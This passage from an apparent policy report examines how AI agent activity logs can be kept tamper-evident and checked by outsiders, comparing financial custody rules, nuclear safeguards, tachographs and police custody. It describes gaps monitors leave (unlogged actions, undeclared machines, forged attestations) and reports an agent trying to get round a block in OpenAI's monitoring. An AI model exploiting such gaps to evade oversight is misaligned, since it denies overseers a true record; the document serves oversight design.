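| Hash chain kept by the custodian | One hash per entry | Nothing until they receive the log | Anyone who can edit entries but can't recompute the chain |
| Signatures with the custodian's key | Noticeable for every entry, negligible for checkpoints | Nothing until they receive the log | Intruders and employees who can't use the key |
| Outside timestamps | One short request per checkpoint | A hash and the time | A custodian that rewrites the log later, unless it had prepared a second version |
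| One witness | A short message per checkpoint, plus somebody to run the witness | The number of entries and a few hashes | A custodian that rewrites old entries or shows two versions, if the witness is honest |
| Several witnesses | The same for each witness, plus delays when some are offline | The same, for each witness | The same custodian, even if it corrupts some of the witnesses |
| Public log of full entries | Outside storage and registration of every entry | Everything | The custodian, with anyone able to check |

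The number of entries can be sensitive. A witness that receives it every ten seconds can see how busy the developer's agents are, when they stop and how fast the business is growing, so a competitor would be a poor choice of witness. Inclusion proofs can also reveal a little about neighbouring entries, because they may contain those entries' hashes. Short entries, like email addresses, are easy to recover by hashing guesses and comparing the results. Adding a random value to each entry before hashing prevents this kind of guessing.

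If a firm worries only about its own staff changing the log, a signed chain is enough, as long as the people who manage the log can't use the signing key. A developer that wants a regulator or customer to believe its log needs at least one witness that the regulator or customer trusts. Publishing full entries makes sense only for agents whose actions are public anyway, such as those that edit an encyclopedia.

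### What none of these methods detects

None of these methods can expose an action that never reached the log or an entry that was false when the software wrote it. Dai and colleagues, for example, had a harness seal false entries. Only comparing the log with an independent record can reveal either problem.

A witness can even make a false entry more convincing. If entry 2 had read "40" from the start, the witness would have countersigned it in good faith, and a reader might trust it more as a result.

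The developer can also refuse to produce the log, or destroy it. A witness could then show that the developer had a log of 4,211,006 entries on a certain date, which would disprove any claim that no records existed. The witness couldn't supply the entries, because it holds only hashes. Crosby and Wallach accept this limit and rely on extra copies of the log to keep the entries available. Those copies would have to be stored where the developer can't delete them.

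## Outside custody and surprise checks in finance

Storing a copy of the log outside the developer raises questions such as who can read the copy and who may demand it. A witness that holds only hashes can mostly avoid these questions. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has dealt with similar questions for two kinds of firm. Investment advisers manage other people's money and may be in a position to take it, and a custody rule covers their clients' assets. Brokers keep the records that regulators use to check them, and a separate rule covers those records. An outside store for agent logs would need parts of both rules.

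### The custody rule for advisers

Rule 206(4)-2 covers any registered adviser that holds clients' money or securities, or has the authority to obtain them. An adviser that can withdraw money from a client's bank account therefore has custody even if it never does so. The rule's current form dates from amendments that the SEC (2010) adopted at the end of 2009, and it has three main safeguards:

- A "qualified custodian", usually a bank or a broker, holds the assets, either in the client's name or in an account that contains only clients' assets.
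- The custodian sends each client a statement at least every quarter, listing the holdings and every transaction. The client can compare it with whatever the adviser sends.
- An independent accountant verifies the assets at least once a year, on a date that the accountant chooses without warning and varies from year to year.

The accountant must also report any material discrepancy to the SEC within one business day. If it resigns or the adviser dismisses it, it has four business days to file a statement explaining any problems with the examination that contributed to its departure. Some firms wanted these statements kept private, but the SEC refused because a client who sees that an adviser often changes accountants may want to ask why.

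Many advisers asked why they needed a surprise examination if an outside bank already held the assets. The SEC pointed to four recent cases in which it had alleged that advisers took assets from independent custodians. In one settled case, the owner of a small advisory firm allegedly took more than $400,000 from a client's account over nearly a year and falsified the client's statements. A bank that follows an authorised adviser's instructions can pay out money without knowing that anything is wrong.

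The SEC exempted advisers from surprise checks if their only power over client assets is to deduct their own fees, partly because an accountant who verifies assets would not notice an excessive fee. For investment funds, it also accepted an ordinary annual audit in place of a surprise check. The adviser knows the audit date but can't anticipate which transactions the auditor will test.

### When the adviser is its own custodian

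An adviser may also act as custodian or use an affiliate, which is much like a developer keeping its own logs. Some commenters wanted the SEC to forbid this. The SEC declined because a ban could have ended many accounts popular with small investors, whose adviser and broker are often the same firm. It encouraged outside custody as a best practice and added requirements for advisers that don't use it.

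Once a year, an independent accountant must report whether the custodian's controls are well designed and have worked. The accountant must also verify that the custodian's records agree with those of a custodian outside the group, such as the central depository for US shares. To do this, the accountant can ask the outside custodian directly about a sample of holdings, or check that the data came from that custodian unaltered. The accountants who write this report and carry out the surprise examination must be registered with the PCAOB and subject to its regular inspections.

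The SEC added the report because the surprise examination alone would have been partly circular. An accountant verifying assets relies to some extent on the custodian's reports, and in these cases the adviser or its affiliate writes them.

The rule's broad definition of affiliates includes any firm that controls the adviser, is controlled by it or has the same owner. The rule presumes that a holder of 25% of a company's votes controls it. An adviser that has custody only through an affiliate still needs the control report, but it can avoid the surprise examination if the affiliate operates independently, the two share no premises or supervision, and the adviser's staff have no access to the assets.

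### The confirmation missing in the Madoff fraud

Bernard Madoff's firm was its clients' adviser, broker and custodian. As custodian, it sent them their account statements, and until the fraud collapsed in December 2008, those statements listed shares the firm had never bought.

The missing safeguard was confirmation from outside the firm that the shares existed. If the central depository had sent a list of the firm's holdings straight to an examiner, the examiner could have compared it with the clients' statements and found that the shares didn't exist. A list that passed through Madoff's office first would have been much less reliable, because the firm could have altered it.

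The Madoff scandal inspired the 2009 amendments, according to National Law Review's *SEC Adopts Madoff Inspired Custody Rules*. Previously, an adviser could send the quarterly statements itself, instead of the custodian, if it underwent an annual surprise examination. The amendments ended that option and extended the examination to most advisers with custody. The new check against an outside custodian is the change most relevant to Madoff, because statements sent directly by the custodian add no protection when the custodian is committing the fraud.

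The SEC has since tried to change the rule twice. In 2023 it proposed extending the rule to all client assets but later withdrew the proposal, according to Legal 500's *Keys To The Kingdom* (2026). On 1 October 2026 it proposed letting advisers hold clients' crypto assets themselves when no qualified custodian will take them. Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Crypto Custody Rules For Investment Advisers And Regulated Funds* lists the conditions. The adviser would have to confirm in writing every quarter that no custodian was available, have at least two people authorise transactions jointly, obtain an outside control report every year and send clients quarterly statements. Advisers could not use cost as a reason for holding the assets themselves, according to A&O Shearman's *SEC Proposes Crypto Asset Custody Framework For Investment Advisers And Regulated Funds* (2026).

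The same proposal would drop the PCAOB requirement but still require an independent accountant. According to Proskauer's *SEC Proposes Custody Rule Modernizations For Investment Advisers And Investment Companies* (2026), the SEC's reason is that PCAOB inspections focus on audits of public companies and don't cover work done only for the custody rule. In 2009 the SEC acknowledged the same limit but expected the inspections to improve accountants' other work indirectly. The proposal has not taken effect and is open for comment until 7 December 2026, according to Dechert's *Proposed Custody Rules For Investment Advisers And Registered Funds* (2026).

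The crypto exception would be a good model for handling a developer that claims no outsider can hold its logs safely. The developer could be required to justify that claim every quarter, and to hand over the logs once a suitable store existed.

### Rule 17a-4 and the officer who replaced the outsider

Rule 17a-4, which governs how brokers preserve their records, used to require that electronic records be kept in storage that nobody could rewrite or erase. In 2022 the SEC added an alternative, a system with an audit trail complete enough to recreate the original of any changed or deleted record (SEC, 2022). The SEC concluded that the alternative set a specific, testable outcome and let firms use their existing business systems, according to Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2022).

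For agent logs, the audit-trail option protects well against a careless employee but less well against the developer, because the developer administers the system that keeps the old versions.

The rule also required brokers to engage an outside party that could download their electronic records. That party had to file a written promise with the body that examines the broker, agreeing to give regulators prompt help with access. This was meant to get regulators the records if the firm failed or was unable to provide them, according to Forvis Mazars' *SEC Updates Broker Dealer Record Keeping Rules*. Since 2022, one of the broker's own executive officers can make the promise instead. The officer may name up to two employees as stand-ins and up to three specialists to help, but remains responsible, according to Mondaq's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements*.

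There are practical arguments for using an insider. An outside party needs standing access to a system it does not run, which costs money and gives attackers another way in. An officer can have the firm's own specialists retrieve the records, and regulators have a named person to hold responsible. The SEC first proposed replacing the outside party with an officer, but its final rule allows either.

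The change gave up independence from the firm. Vedder Price's *SEC Amends Rules Regarding Preservation of Electronic Records and Recordkeeping Requirements* describes the outside option as an "unaffiliated third party". An outsider with working access could hand over records that the firm's management wanted to withhold, but an officer would have to defy an employer to do so. The officer's promise is therefore weakest when regulators most need it. Personal responsibility reduces this problem, but a developer that adopted the same arrangement would still be vouching for itself.

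Companies that store a broker's records usually have to make a separate promise to produce complete copies. Cloud companies said they couldn't make this promise because the broker controls the system and access to the records. The SEC now lets a cloud company promise instead to help regulators "within its ability" and not to obstruct access, provided the broker can open the records without the cloud company's help. A cloud company that stores encrypted files without the key could presumably keep this promise by handing over files that regulators couldn't read. A broker can therefore rent storage from an outside company without giving it custody of the records.

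These rules may change again. The SEC's spring 2026 agenda included amendments to the record rules for brokers and advisers, according to Sidley's *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking* (2026).

### An outside store for agent logs

Suppose a developer's agent pays suppliers' invoices for 500 business customers. The financial safeguards could be adapted as follows.

| Question | Arrangement for the payment agent | Model in finance |
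|---|---|---|
| Who holds the copy? | A storage firm outside the developer's group receives each entry from the tool gateway as soon as the gateway writes it | Qualified custodian |
| Who holds the keys? | An audit firm, a trustee and a regulator hold one part each, and any two parts open the files | Joint authorisation in the 2026 crypto proposal |
| Who may demand the records? | A regulator, a court or the appointed examiner, without the developer's consent | Written promise under Rule 17a-4 |
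| Who receives records directly? | Each customer gets a monthly statement of the payments the agent made from its account | Custodian's quarterly statement |
| Who checks them? | An independent examiner compares the stored log with the bank's own list, without notice | Surprise examination and check against an outside custodian |

The storage firm should make its promise to the regulator as well as to the developer, because the developer could end an ordinary contract just before a dispute. If the developer changes storage firms or examiners, the outgoing firm should publish its reasons, as accountants must under the custody rule. The 25% test would be a sensible first check on whether the storage firm is outside the developer's group. Brokers' cloud companies must also help a trustee winding up a failed broker to get access to its records, and the same duty would keep a bankrupt developer's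 logs available.

The developer doesn't need a part of the decryption key because it has its own readable copy. It encrypts each file with a public key, and any two of the outside holders can decrypt the file without the developer's help. For the monthly statements, the gateway can encrypt a second copy of each payment entry with the customer's key. The storage firm then forwards entries it can't read.

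Statements of an agent's activity should go straight to the customer. The SEC told advisers that finding a statement on the custodian's website showed only that it was available, not that the client had received it. A page on the developer's dashboard would be even weaker evidence, because the developer could change what the page displays. Under the custody rule, a client can name an independent representative to receive statements. A consumer group could do this for people who use an agent but would never read its log.

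A supplier whose invoice the agent rejected isn't a customer, so the storage firm doesn't know whom to notify. The agent's message to the supplier could include a reference number for requesting the entry. An agent that works only on the developer's own code may not affect any outsiders, so the examiner and the right to demand records would matter more.

For the surprise check, the examiner might draw 300 payments at random from the bank's list for the past quarter and look for each one in the stored log. If the log omits 1% of payments, the chance that the sample contains at least one of them is about

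1 − 0.99^300 = 95%.

If the log omits only one payment in a thousand, the chance falls to 26%, and the examiner would need a sample of about 3,000 to get back to 95%.

The examiner can check the entries for any past hour without arriving unannounced, because the developer no longer controls those entries and can't alter them. Unannounced visits are still useful for checking anything the developer could switch on just for an announced inspection, such as routing every agent through the gateway.

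### How much to deposit

A developer could deposit readable entries, encrypted entries, or only checkpoints. The storage figures use the earlier example of 10 million actions a day, with entries kept for 180 days and a checkpoint every ten seconds.

| | Full deposit | Encrypted deposit | Checkpoints only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage needed | 7.2 terabytes | About 7.2 terabytes | About 3 gigabytes |
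| If the developer refuses to produce the log | The store supplies it | The store and two key holders supply it | Nobody can supply it, but outsiders can prove it existed |
| If the developer alters its own copy | A comparison shows what changed | A comparison after decryption shows what changed | The hashes no longer match, but the original text may be lost |
| What a thief gets from the store | Everything in the entries | Sizes and times, unless the thief also has two parts of the key | Entry counts, times and hashes |
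| Direct statements to customers | The store can write them | The developer's gateway must prepare them | Not possible |

Checkpoints are enough if the main worry is that the log will be edited later and a regulator can compel the developer to produce it. Encrypted deposit seems better for agents that spend money or change other people's data, since a developer facing a large claim may prefer being penalized for losing its records to handing them over. Full deposit is hard to justify unless outsiders already receive the same information in the ordinary course of business.

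The store can't tell an encrypted log from random data. A developer could upload rubbish for months, deliberately or because of a software fault, and nobody would know until an investigator tried to open it. At each check, the examiner should therefore have a few randomly chosen files decrypted and compare them with the checkpoints.

### Secrets and theft

The objection that outside custody exposes secrets came up in finance too. A few commenters told the SEC that a client's wish for privacy should sometimes outweigh the benefit of receiving statements directly from the custodian. The SEC answered that the protection these statements gave was worth substantially more than the privacy, and that contracts could limit what the custodian did with the information. The American Bar Association had argued that contracts would be inadequate and possibly very costly, but the SEC noted that the association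 had offered no support for this.

This answer only partly applies to agents. A custodian's statement lists holdings and transactions, but a transcript may contain source code, passwords or medical details, and a contract can't prevent someone from stealing them. The developer should therefore deposit the core fields and hashes of the transcripts in the outside store, and keep the transcripts itself. An investigator would still depend on the developer to produce the transcripts.

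A store that served several developers would also be an attractive target for thieves. With encrypted deposit, a thief would need the files and two parts of the key from separate organisations. Stealing the readable copy from the developer would usually be easier, so the extra risk from the store is probably small. But a flaw in the encryption software could expose every developer's records at once. Using more than one storage firm and deleting files when their retention period ends would limit the damage.

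### Actions leave no balance

The comparison with finance fails when an auditor needs to check whether an agent's records are complete. If a client's statement lists 10,000 shares and the depository holds 9,600, the accountant knows that 400 are missing, even without knowing who took them or when. Every past transaction affects the balance, so one count can reveal a theft that nobody recorded. An agent's actions have no such total. If an agent reads a confidential file and the software doesn't log it, the file is still there afterwards, so counting the files would not reveal the missing entry.

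Even in finance, an examiner can't verify every asset by counting it. Ownership of some privately sold securities is recorded only in the issuing company's books, so a client has little way to verify that they exist. The 2009 amendments required accountants to confirm these holdings with the issuer. The equivalent for AI agents is to confirm an action with the system that received it, which works only if the examiner knows which systems to check.

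Some agent actions produce something close to a balance. The payment agent's transfers change bank accounts that its customers can check, and an outside email provider can count the messages it delivered. An examiner can build a surprise check around totals like these. But when an agent works inside the developer's own network, the developer usually runs every system that could supply a total.

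## Recorders kept on the monitored party's premises

Some evidence about an agent stays on the developer's site. A developer can send a list of the agent's actions to an outside store, but it may refuse to send full transcripts, and the chips that run the agent have to stay in the data centre. Nuclear plants, lorries and police cells present the same problem. Outsiders check them by placing equipment or people on the premises, where the monitored party controls the doors and the power supply.

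### Nuclear safeguards

A plant that processes plutonium keeps its own accounts of what it holds. Its government reports them to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert civilian material to weapons. The reports in the IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* include an initial report, reports of later changes in stock, and a material balance report for each accounting period. The balance comes from an equation that the U.S. Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted for* sets out:

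material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If the plant holds only items that staff can count, such as sealed fuel rods, the answer should be zero, and any other answer calls for an investigation. Powders and liquids are harder because staff have to measure them, and every measurement has some error.

In an invented example, a plant opens the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 400, ships 380 and closes with 514:

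500 + 400 − 380 − 514 = 6 kilograms unaccounted for

Suppose each of the four totals has a standard error of 2 kilograms. Independent errors partly cancel, so the standard error of the balance is √(2² + 2² + 2² + 2²) = 4 kilograms, not 8. Measurement error alone would produce an apparent loss of 6 kilograms or more about 7% of the time. If the inspectors accept false alarms in 5% of periods, they investigate only losses above 6.6 kilograms, so they would not investigate this loss of 6 kilograms.

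The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough to make a bomb. If a thief took 8 kilograms from this plant, the balance would raise the alarm about 64% of the time. At a plant ten times as large with the same percentage errors, the alarm threshold would be 66 kilograms, and the same theft would raise the alarm only 7% of the time, hardly more often than if nothing were missing.

Inspectors therefore don't rely on the plant's figures alone. They weigh containers themselves and send samples to the agency's laboratories. If they use one of the plant's instruments, they want a signed copy of each reading, taken as close to the sensor as possible, before the plant's computers can change it. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, considers physical inventories the most reliable way to detect slow losses, although other monitoring gives an earlier warning.

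Seals and cameras cover the time between measurements. A seal shows whether somebody has opened a container, though it can't prevent it. Cameras in tamper-evident housings record the routes by which material could leave, and sign their images so that the plant can't substitute others. If the seal is intact and the images show no movement, the inspectors can rely on their last measurement of that container. The agency calls this continuity of knowledge.

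Iran showed how much this kind of monitoring depends on the host's cooperation. In February 2021, it stopped giving the IAEA the recordings from some of the agency's cameras. The cameras kept running, but Iran held the data and offered to release it only if the United States lifted sanctions. In June 2022, after the agency's board criticised it on a separate matter, Iran removed 27 cameras. It allowed the agency to reinstall some in 2023, but that couldn't fill the gap in the records. Inspectors could still weigh Iran's declared enriched uranium, because it was still there, but they could no longer establish how many centrifuges Iran had built in the meantime. Most agent actions are like the centrifuge work, since they leave no stock that an inspector could measure afterwards.

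Inspectors can also miss sites that were never declared to them. Until 1991, the IAEA checked the nuclear material Iraq had declared while Iraq pursued a secret weapons programme. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places, but only in states that accept it. A developer could likewise put a perfect recorder on every machine it declares and run agents on machines it doesn't declare.

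In the nuclear system, the agency reports how much material is unaccounted for and how accurate that figure is, without having to prove who took it or why. An examiner of agent logs could easily report unmatched actions in the same way, without accusing anyone, and the developer would then have to explain them.

### The tachograph

EU rules normally limit lorry and coach drivers to nine hours of driving a day and require a 45-minute break after four and a half hours. A haulier that ignores the limits can undercut its competitors. The main evidence against it comes from a tachograph, a device in the cab of its own lorry that records when the driver drives, works and rests.

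The European Commission's *Measures enhancing the effectiveness and efficiency of the tachograph system* (2011) describes the tachograph's basic design. A motion sensor detects movement and sends this information by cable to a unit in the cab. The digital version encrypts the data and stores it both in that unit and on the driver's personal card. An approved workshop seals the equipment and pairs the sensor with the unit cryptographically, so the unit can reject signals from a different sensor. The haulier owns the lorry but isn't supposed to be able to change the recorder without leaving a trace.

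The same assessment describes the digital tachograph as "a tamper-proof way of recording driving data", but it also discusses weak seals, vulnerable encryption, misused driver cards, and fraudulent or careless workshops. In 2007–08, inspectors found about 300,000 offences involving recording equipment in nine million roadside checks, or roughly 3%. British authorities reported fraud or manipulation in 10 to 20% of their checks.

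The EU's response was the smart tachograph, compulsory in new lorries since June 2019. It uses satellite positions as a second way to tell whether the vehicle is moving, according to CORTE, ETF, IRU and SQUARIS's *TRACE 2 Enforcement Guidance Document on Regulation (EU) No 165/2014* (2023), which contractors wrote for the Commission. If the sensor indicates that the lorry is parked but the satellite positions put it on a motorway, the tachograph can flag the conflict. A second version, compulsory in new vehicles since August 2023, also records border crossings and is meant to check that the satellite signal is genuine. That check wasn't ready in time, so the first units were sold without it and need a workshop visit to add it.

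Officers at the roadside can also read a short status report from a smart tachograph by radio. It includes power interruptions, sensor faults, attempted security breaches, clock changes and the last two calibrations. Most of the event flags cover the previous ten days. Officers use the report to decide which lorries to stop, and must confirm any problem in a full check. The European Labour Authority says inspectors chose vehicles this way during a recent week of joint checks.

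An agent recorder could borrow this idea by sending an outsider a signed report every hour with its software version and the number of restarts, clock changes and lost entries. The report would reveal none of the developer's secrets, and the outsider would know which hours to ask about.

In 2021–22, the latest period with EU-wide figures, officers checked 3.56 million vehicles at the roadside and found 1.53 million offences, according to the Commission report reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2024)405* (2024). Manipulation and misuse of tachographs made up 6% of these offences, up from 4% in 2019–20, according to the European Commission's *Social rules in road transport* (2024). If those rounded shares apply to the totals, the number of these tachograph offences rose from about 54,000 to 92,000 while the number of vehicles checked fell by 13%.

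More drivers may have been cheating, or officers may have become better at noticing. The figures don't show which, but countries differ so much that enforcement must explain part of the result. In the Netherlands, manipulation and misuse made up 35% of roadside offences. The figures are also weak evidence of whether the smart tachograph works, since only 2% of the vehicles checked had one. Germany recorded 75,474 irregularities involving tachographs and driver cards in 2025, according to Interia's *Niemcy wzięli się za ciężarówki z zagranicy*, but this total includes missing records and improper use as well as manipulation.

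Better recorders also require trained people and equipment to read them. Between 2019–20 and 2021–22, the number of officers trained to analyse digital tachographs fell from 20,058 to 17,081, and the number of units of analysis equipment fell from about 13,000 to 8,336. Romania checked 21.3% of drivers' working days, by far the highest share in the EU, and found only 0.18 offences per 100 days. It also reported having no analysis equipment. That may be a reporting error, but a high number of checks doesn't prove that the checks were thorough.

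Spanish courts have treated falsification as forgery of official documents since a Supreme Court ruling in 2020, with sentences of six months to three years, according to trans.info. Prosecutors can convict the company's owner only if they prove that the owner took part in the falsification, ordered it or knowingly allowed it. The same difficulty would arise if a developer's engineer switched off a recorder and the managers denied knowing about it.

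### Police detention in England and Wales

Police who arrest a suspect control the building, the staff and usually the cameras. The Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 and its code of practice therefore separate custody from investigation. A custody officer, normally a sergeant or above, decides whether to detain the suspect and is responsible for the suspect's treatment. That officer can't be involved in investigating the offence.

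Custody staff must open a custody record as soon as practicable after a suspect arrives. It covers the grounds for detention, requests for a lawyer, medical care, meals and cell checks, and each entry shows the time and who made it. The suspect's lawyer can inspect the record during the detention. The suspect can ask for a copy on leaving or within the next 12 months.

The police also have a reason to keep the record complete. A court can exclude a confession if officers broke the detention rules, so a missing entry may prevent a conviction. In the March email case, by contrast, losing a log could only help the firm.

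But a custody officer works for the same force as the investigators, much as a developer's security team works for the same company as its agent engineers. For this reason, Parliament added outside volunteers who visit without warning and talk to detainees. According to The Conversation, about 2,000 volunteers make 11,000 visits a year in pairs, and they visit each custody block roughly once a week. If a visit lasts two hours, the volunteers are present for about 1% of the week.

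Kendall (2025) concluded in *What’s wrong with the Independent Custody Visiting Scheme?* that custody visits had no effect on police behaviour. A retired solicitor and former visitor, he observed visits in one area, interviewed those involved and spoke privately to some detainees. The conversations in the cells didn't encourage detainees to confide in the visitors, so the visitors didn't hear about problems. The visitors met custody staff often, learned the work from experienced visitors and largely came to share the police's view of it. They rarely challenged officers. None of the visits during his research took place at night, when he thinks things often go wrong.

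The study covered one area, so it can't show how the scheme works everywhere, and it couldn't compare stations with and without visits. It would also be hard to see whether officers behaved better because a visitor might arrive. The 2025 paper is not peer-reviewed, though it draws on his doctoral research. His account of why the visits fail rests on things he could observe, which makes it more convincing than the claim that they have no effect at all.

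The visitors also depend on locally elected Police and Crime Commissioners, who recruit, train, manage and dismiss them and must approve any public statements they make, according to the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *Police custody visiting*. Visits began informally in the 1980s and had little general impact. A 2002 law therefore made schemes compulsory throughout England and Wales, but it gave the visitors little power of their own.

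Kendall wants a national body to run the scheme, with properly random visits, including at night. Visitors would have the right to enter immediately and to use their phones to record what they find, and former detainees and defence lawyers would help train them. He also warns that a weak scheme can do harm, because the government can cite it as a reason not to regulate custody further. An AI developer could likewise cite a friendly inspector as a reason not to regulate it further.

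Professional inspectors have more expertise but visit less often. Each custody suite had a full inspection only about once every six years, according to the University of Birmingham in 2021. An evaluation of the inspections by the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, found that senior officers sometimes gave the findings too little attention because they had other priorities. Recommendations that needed money or staff were harder to carry out.

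### Attestation in AI data centres

The nearest equivalent to a sealed tachograph in a data centre is a chip that can prove what software it is running. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) explains the two parts. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of the hardware that keeps a program isolated from the rest of the machine. Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere check which program is in it:

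1. The chip computes a hash of the program as it loads.
2. The outsider sends a random number.
3. The chip signs the hash and the random number with a key that the manufacturer vouches for.
4. The outsider checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved program. The random number shows that the answer is not an old one.

Phones already use such protected areas for fingerprint and face recognition, and cloud companies sell them as "confidential computing". Using them to produce evidence about agents is much newer.

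*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes Omega, a research system that applies attestation to a whole run. The user sends a request, a policy and a random number. Omega fetches the agent's code and model from an outside registry, runs the agent, and hashes the input, policy and result. It then returns the result with a report that covers these hashes and the earlier ones for the model and other software. The report lets the user check that a particular agent and model produced this result from this request.

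That would settle disputes about which version ran. *AI Identity* (2026) distinguishes this kind of proof from SVIP, a technique for attesting that a specific model produced a specific output. But neither proof shows whether the output did any damage. An approved agent can use an approved model to delete the wrong files, and the attestation will still be valid. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) argues that knowing an agent runs on verified hardware is not enough for governance, and calls for signed statements of the agent's capabilities too. Those statements would show what the agent was able to do, as the configuration did in State A of the March case, but not which actions it took.

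*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) comes closest to providing evidence about actions. It proposes AEGIS, a system for agents on large shared computers that attests whether an agent's observed actions fit limits that follow from its authorised job. A job to analyse one dataset, for example, might allow the agent to read that dataset and write to one folder. AEGIS also looks for patterns across agents on the same cluster. The result depends on the quality of the limits and the observations, and an action that AEGIS doesn't observe can't affect it.

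Attestation would probably be most useful for the recorder itself. Suppose the tool gateway's logging program runs in a protected area and signs entries with a key that exists only there. An outsider could then confirm that the program is the approved one, and the developer couldn't write a false entry with that key unless it broke the protection. This closes the gap that witnesses leave before the first checkpoint. The developer could still feed the recorder false information, send actions by another route or turn the machine off.

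The developer also keeps the machine in its own building. Much confidential computing aims to protect customers from a cloud company's software and remote administrators, and chipmakers have often excluded physical attacks from what they promise to prevent. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses physical access to extract attestation keys from current Intel and AMD server processors. Someone with those keys could forge attestations. An outsider who relies on attestation therefore also needs seals, cameras or inspections to show that nobody has opened the server.

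### Network recorders and cameras

A network tap copies data as it passes along a connection. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes taps that log random samples of the data entering or leaving an AI chip. One country would use them to check another's compliance with rules on large-scale AI, so both would first inspect the taps for hidden functions. Ordinary network taps are common products, but taps that two rivals both trust in an AI data centre are still only proposed.

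A tap's position determines what it can record. Connections between a chip and its memory carry terabytes a second through hardware that outsiders would find hard to modify. Connections between servers carry about 100 gigabytes a second and are easier to tap, but their traffic reveals less about what the chips are doing. Even a 1% sample of a fully used 100-gigabyte connection would take up 86 terabytes a day. By comparison, the core records for 10 million agent actions take up 40 gigabytes in the earlier storage example.

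Sampling works well for detecting a large training run, which produces the same kind of traffic for weeks, but much less well for monitoring agents. A random 1% sample of messages has a 1% chance of including the one tool call that leaked a file. If the agent made 100 such calls, the chance of capturing at least one would be only 63%. The sample might also include the model's request to run a command but not what the command did, because commands usually run on ordinary processors elsewhere. For agent actions, a full recorder at the tool gateway would be cheaper and more informative than a sample of chip traffic.

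*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that international inspectors install their own cameras inside data centres to make sure that nobody adds, removes or modifies chips. It also proposes joint monitoring of the entrances, which it rates as highly feasible within two years, citing a US–Soviet arms control treaty as a precedent. Data centres already have security cameras and fences, so the difference would be that outsiders control the images. The images could support the claim that the recorders cover every chip in the building, but they couldn't show what an agent did.

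Chip time can also be accounted for in something like the way nuclear material is. A hypothetical data centre with 1,000 AI chips has 720,000 chip-hours available in a 30-day month. Job records account for 690,000 and idle time and repairs for 24,000, which leaves 6,000 unexplained. If the standard error of these figures is 4,000 chip-hours, the discrepancy is no more suspicious than the 6 kilograms of plutonium. Yet 6,000 chip-hours would run a one-chip agent for 250 days. A balance like this could expose a large secret training run, but an agent could do a great deal with an amount of chip time too small to distinguish from measurement error.

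### Who controls the recorder

| Recorder | Who installs it | Who can switch it off | Who reads it | What a gap triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear seals and cameras | IAEA inspectors | The state, by removing them or refusing access | The IAEA, unless the state withholds the data | New measurements where possible, and a report to the agency's board |
| Tachograph | The vehicle manufacturer or an approved workshop | A driver or haulier can interrupt it, but the unit should log the interruption | The haulier, the driver and enforcement officers | A remote flag, a roadside check and possibly a penalty |
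| Custody record | The police | Custody staff, by leaving out an entry | The detainee and lawyer, and visitors with the detainee's consent | Nothing automatic, but a court may exclude evidence |
| Attested agent recorder (proposed use) | The developer or its cloud company | The developer | Anyone to whom the developer sends the reports | Nothing, unless a law or contract provides for it |
| Network tap (proposed) | The developer and outside inspectors together | The developer, by cutting the power or using another connection | Inspectors, on terms that both sides agree | Whatever the agreement provides |

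In all five rows, someone on the premises can stop the recording or bypass it. Better hardware makes this harder to hide, but it can't give an outsider control of the building. The cases differ in how soon someone outside notices and what the consequences are. A haulier whose tachograph loses power may face an inspection within days, while a police force that leaves out an entry may not be questioned about it unless the case reaches court.

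Whoever reads the recorder also needs enough independence to act. Custody visitors can walk into a police station, but they depend on the commissioner for their role. IAEA inspectors work for an outside body, though they can't force a state to reconnect a camera. A regulator or major customer could require an AI developer to let an outsider receive the hourly status reports directly and inspect the site after any unexplained interruption.

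A tool gateway could also refuse to forward an agent's requests whenever the recorder stops. This rule is stronger than any used in the three older systems, since a lorry can keep moving when its tachograph fails and a nuclear plant can keep operating without the agency's cameras. A logging fault would then cause an outage for customers, so the developer would want a backup recorder and perhaps a few minutes' grace for low-risk actions such as reading public pages. Making the agent wait until recording resumes would be reasonable for payments and deletions.

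## Reviewing the records and measuring coverage

Continuous logging produces more records than people can read. *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* (Shapiro, 2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring system for its internal coding agents reviewed tens of millions of sessions in about five months. Even if the total was only 20 million, the lowest number that fits that description, reviewing them by hand at five minutes each would have taken nearly 1,400 people working eight hours a day, every day. Developers therefore have software do most of the reading and pass a small part to staff. An outsider judging such a review needs to know how much of the agents' activity reaches the software and how often the software misses something.

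### From transcript to decision

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI described an expanded version of its system. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised* and Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) report four stages:

1. Small classifiers called activation probes look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. OpenAI has tuned them to flag too much rather than too little.
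2. An AI reviewer reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool calls, looking for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate tests.
3. If the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent reads the available history and reconstructs what happened.
4. For sensitive work, further software compares the transcript with network logs and other data before deciding whether to alert a person.

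The person who receives the alert may dismiss it, stop the run, remove the agent's access or change its instructions. Shapiro describes a case in which an agent had tried to get round a block. OpenAI found that a developer's instructions had accidentally encouraged the attempt. Revising the instructions made such attempts rarer but didn't end them.

Each stage of review misses some violations. In an invented example, a developer runs 100,000 sessions a day, and 20 of them contain a serious violation. The first filter flags 18 of the 20, along with 5% of the harmless sessions, or about 5,000. The AI reviewer then forwards to staff 16 of the 18 and 1% of the flagged harmless sessions. Staff read 66 sessions instead of 100,000, and about a quarter of them contain violations. But the developer never learns of the other four violations, and reading the 66 sessions more carefully wouldn't reveal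 them.

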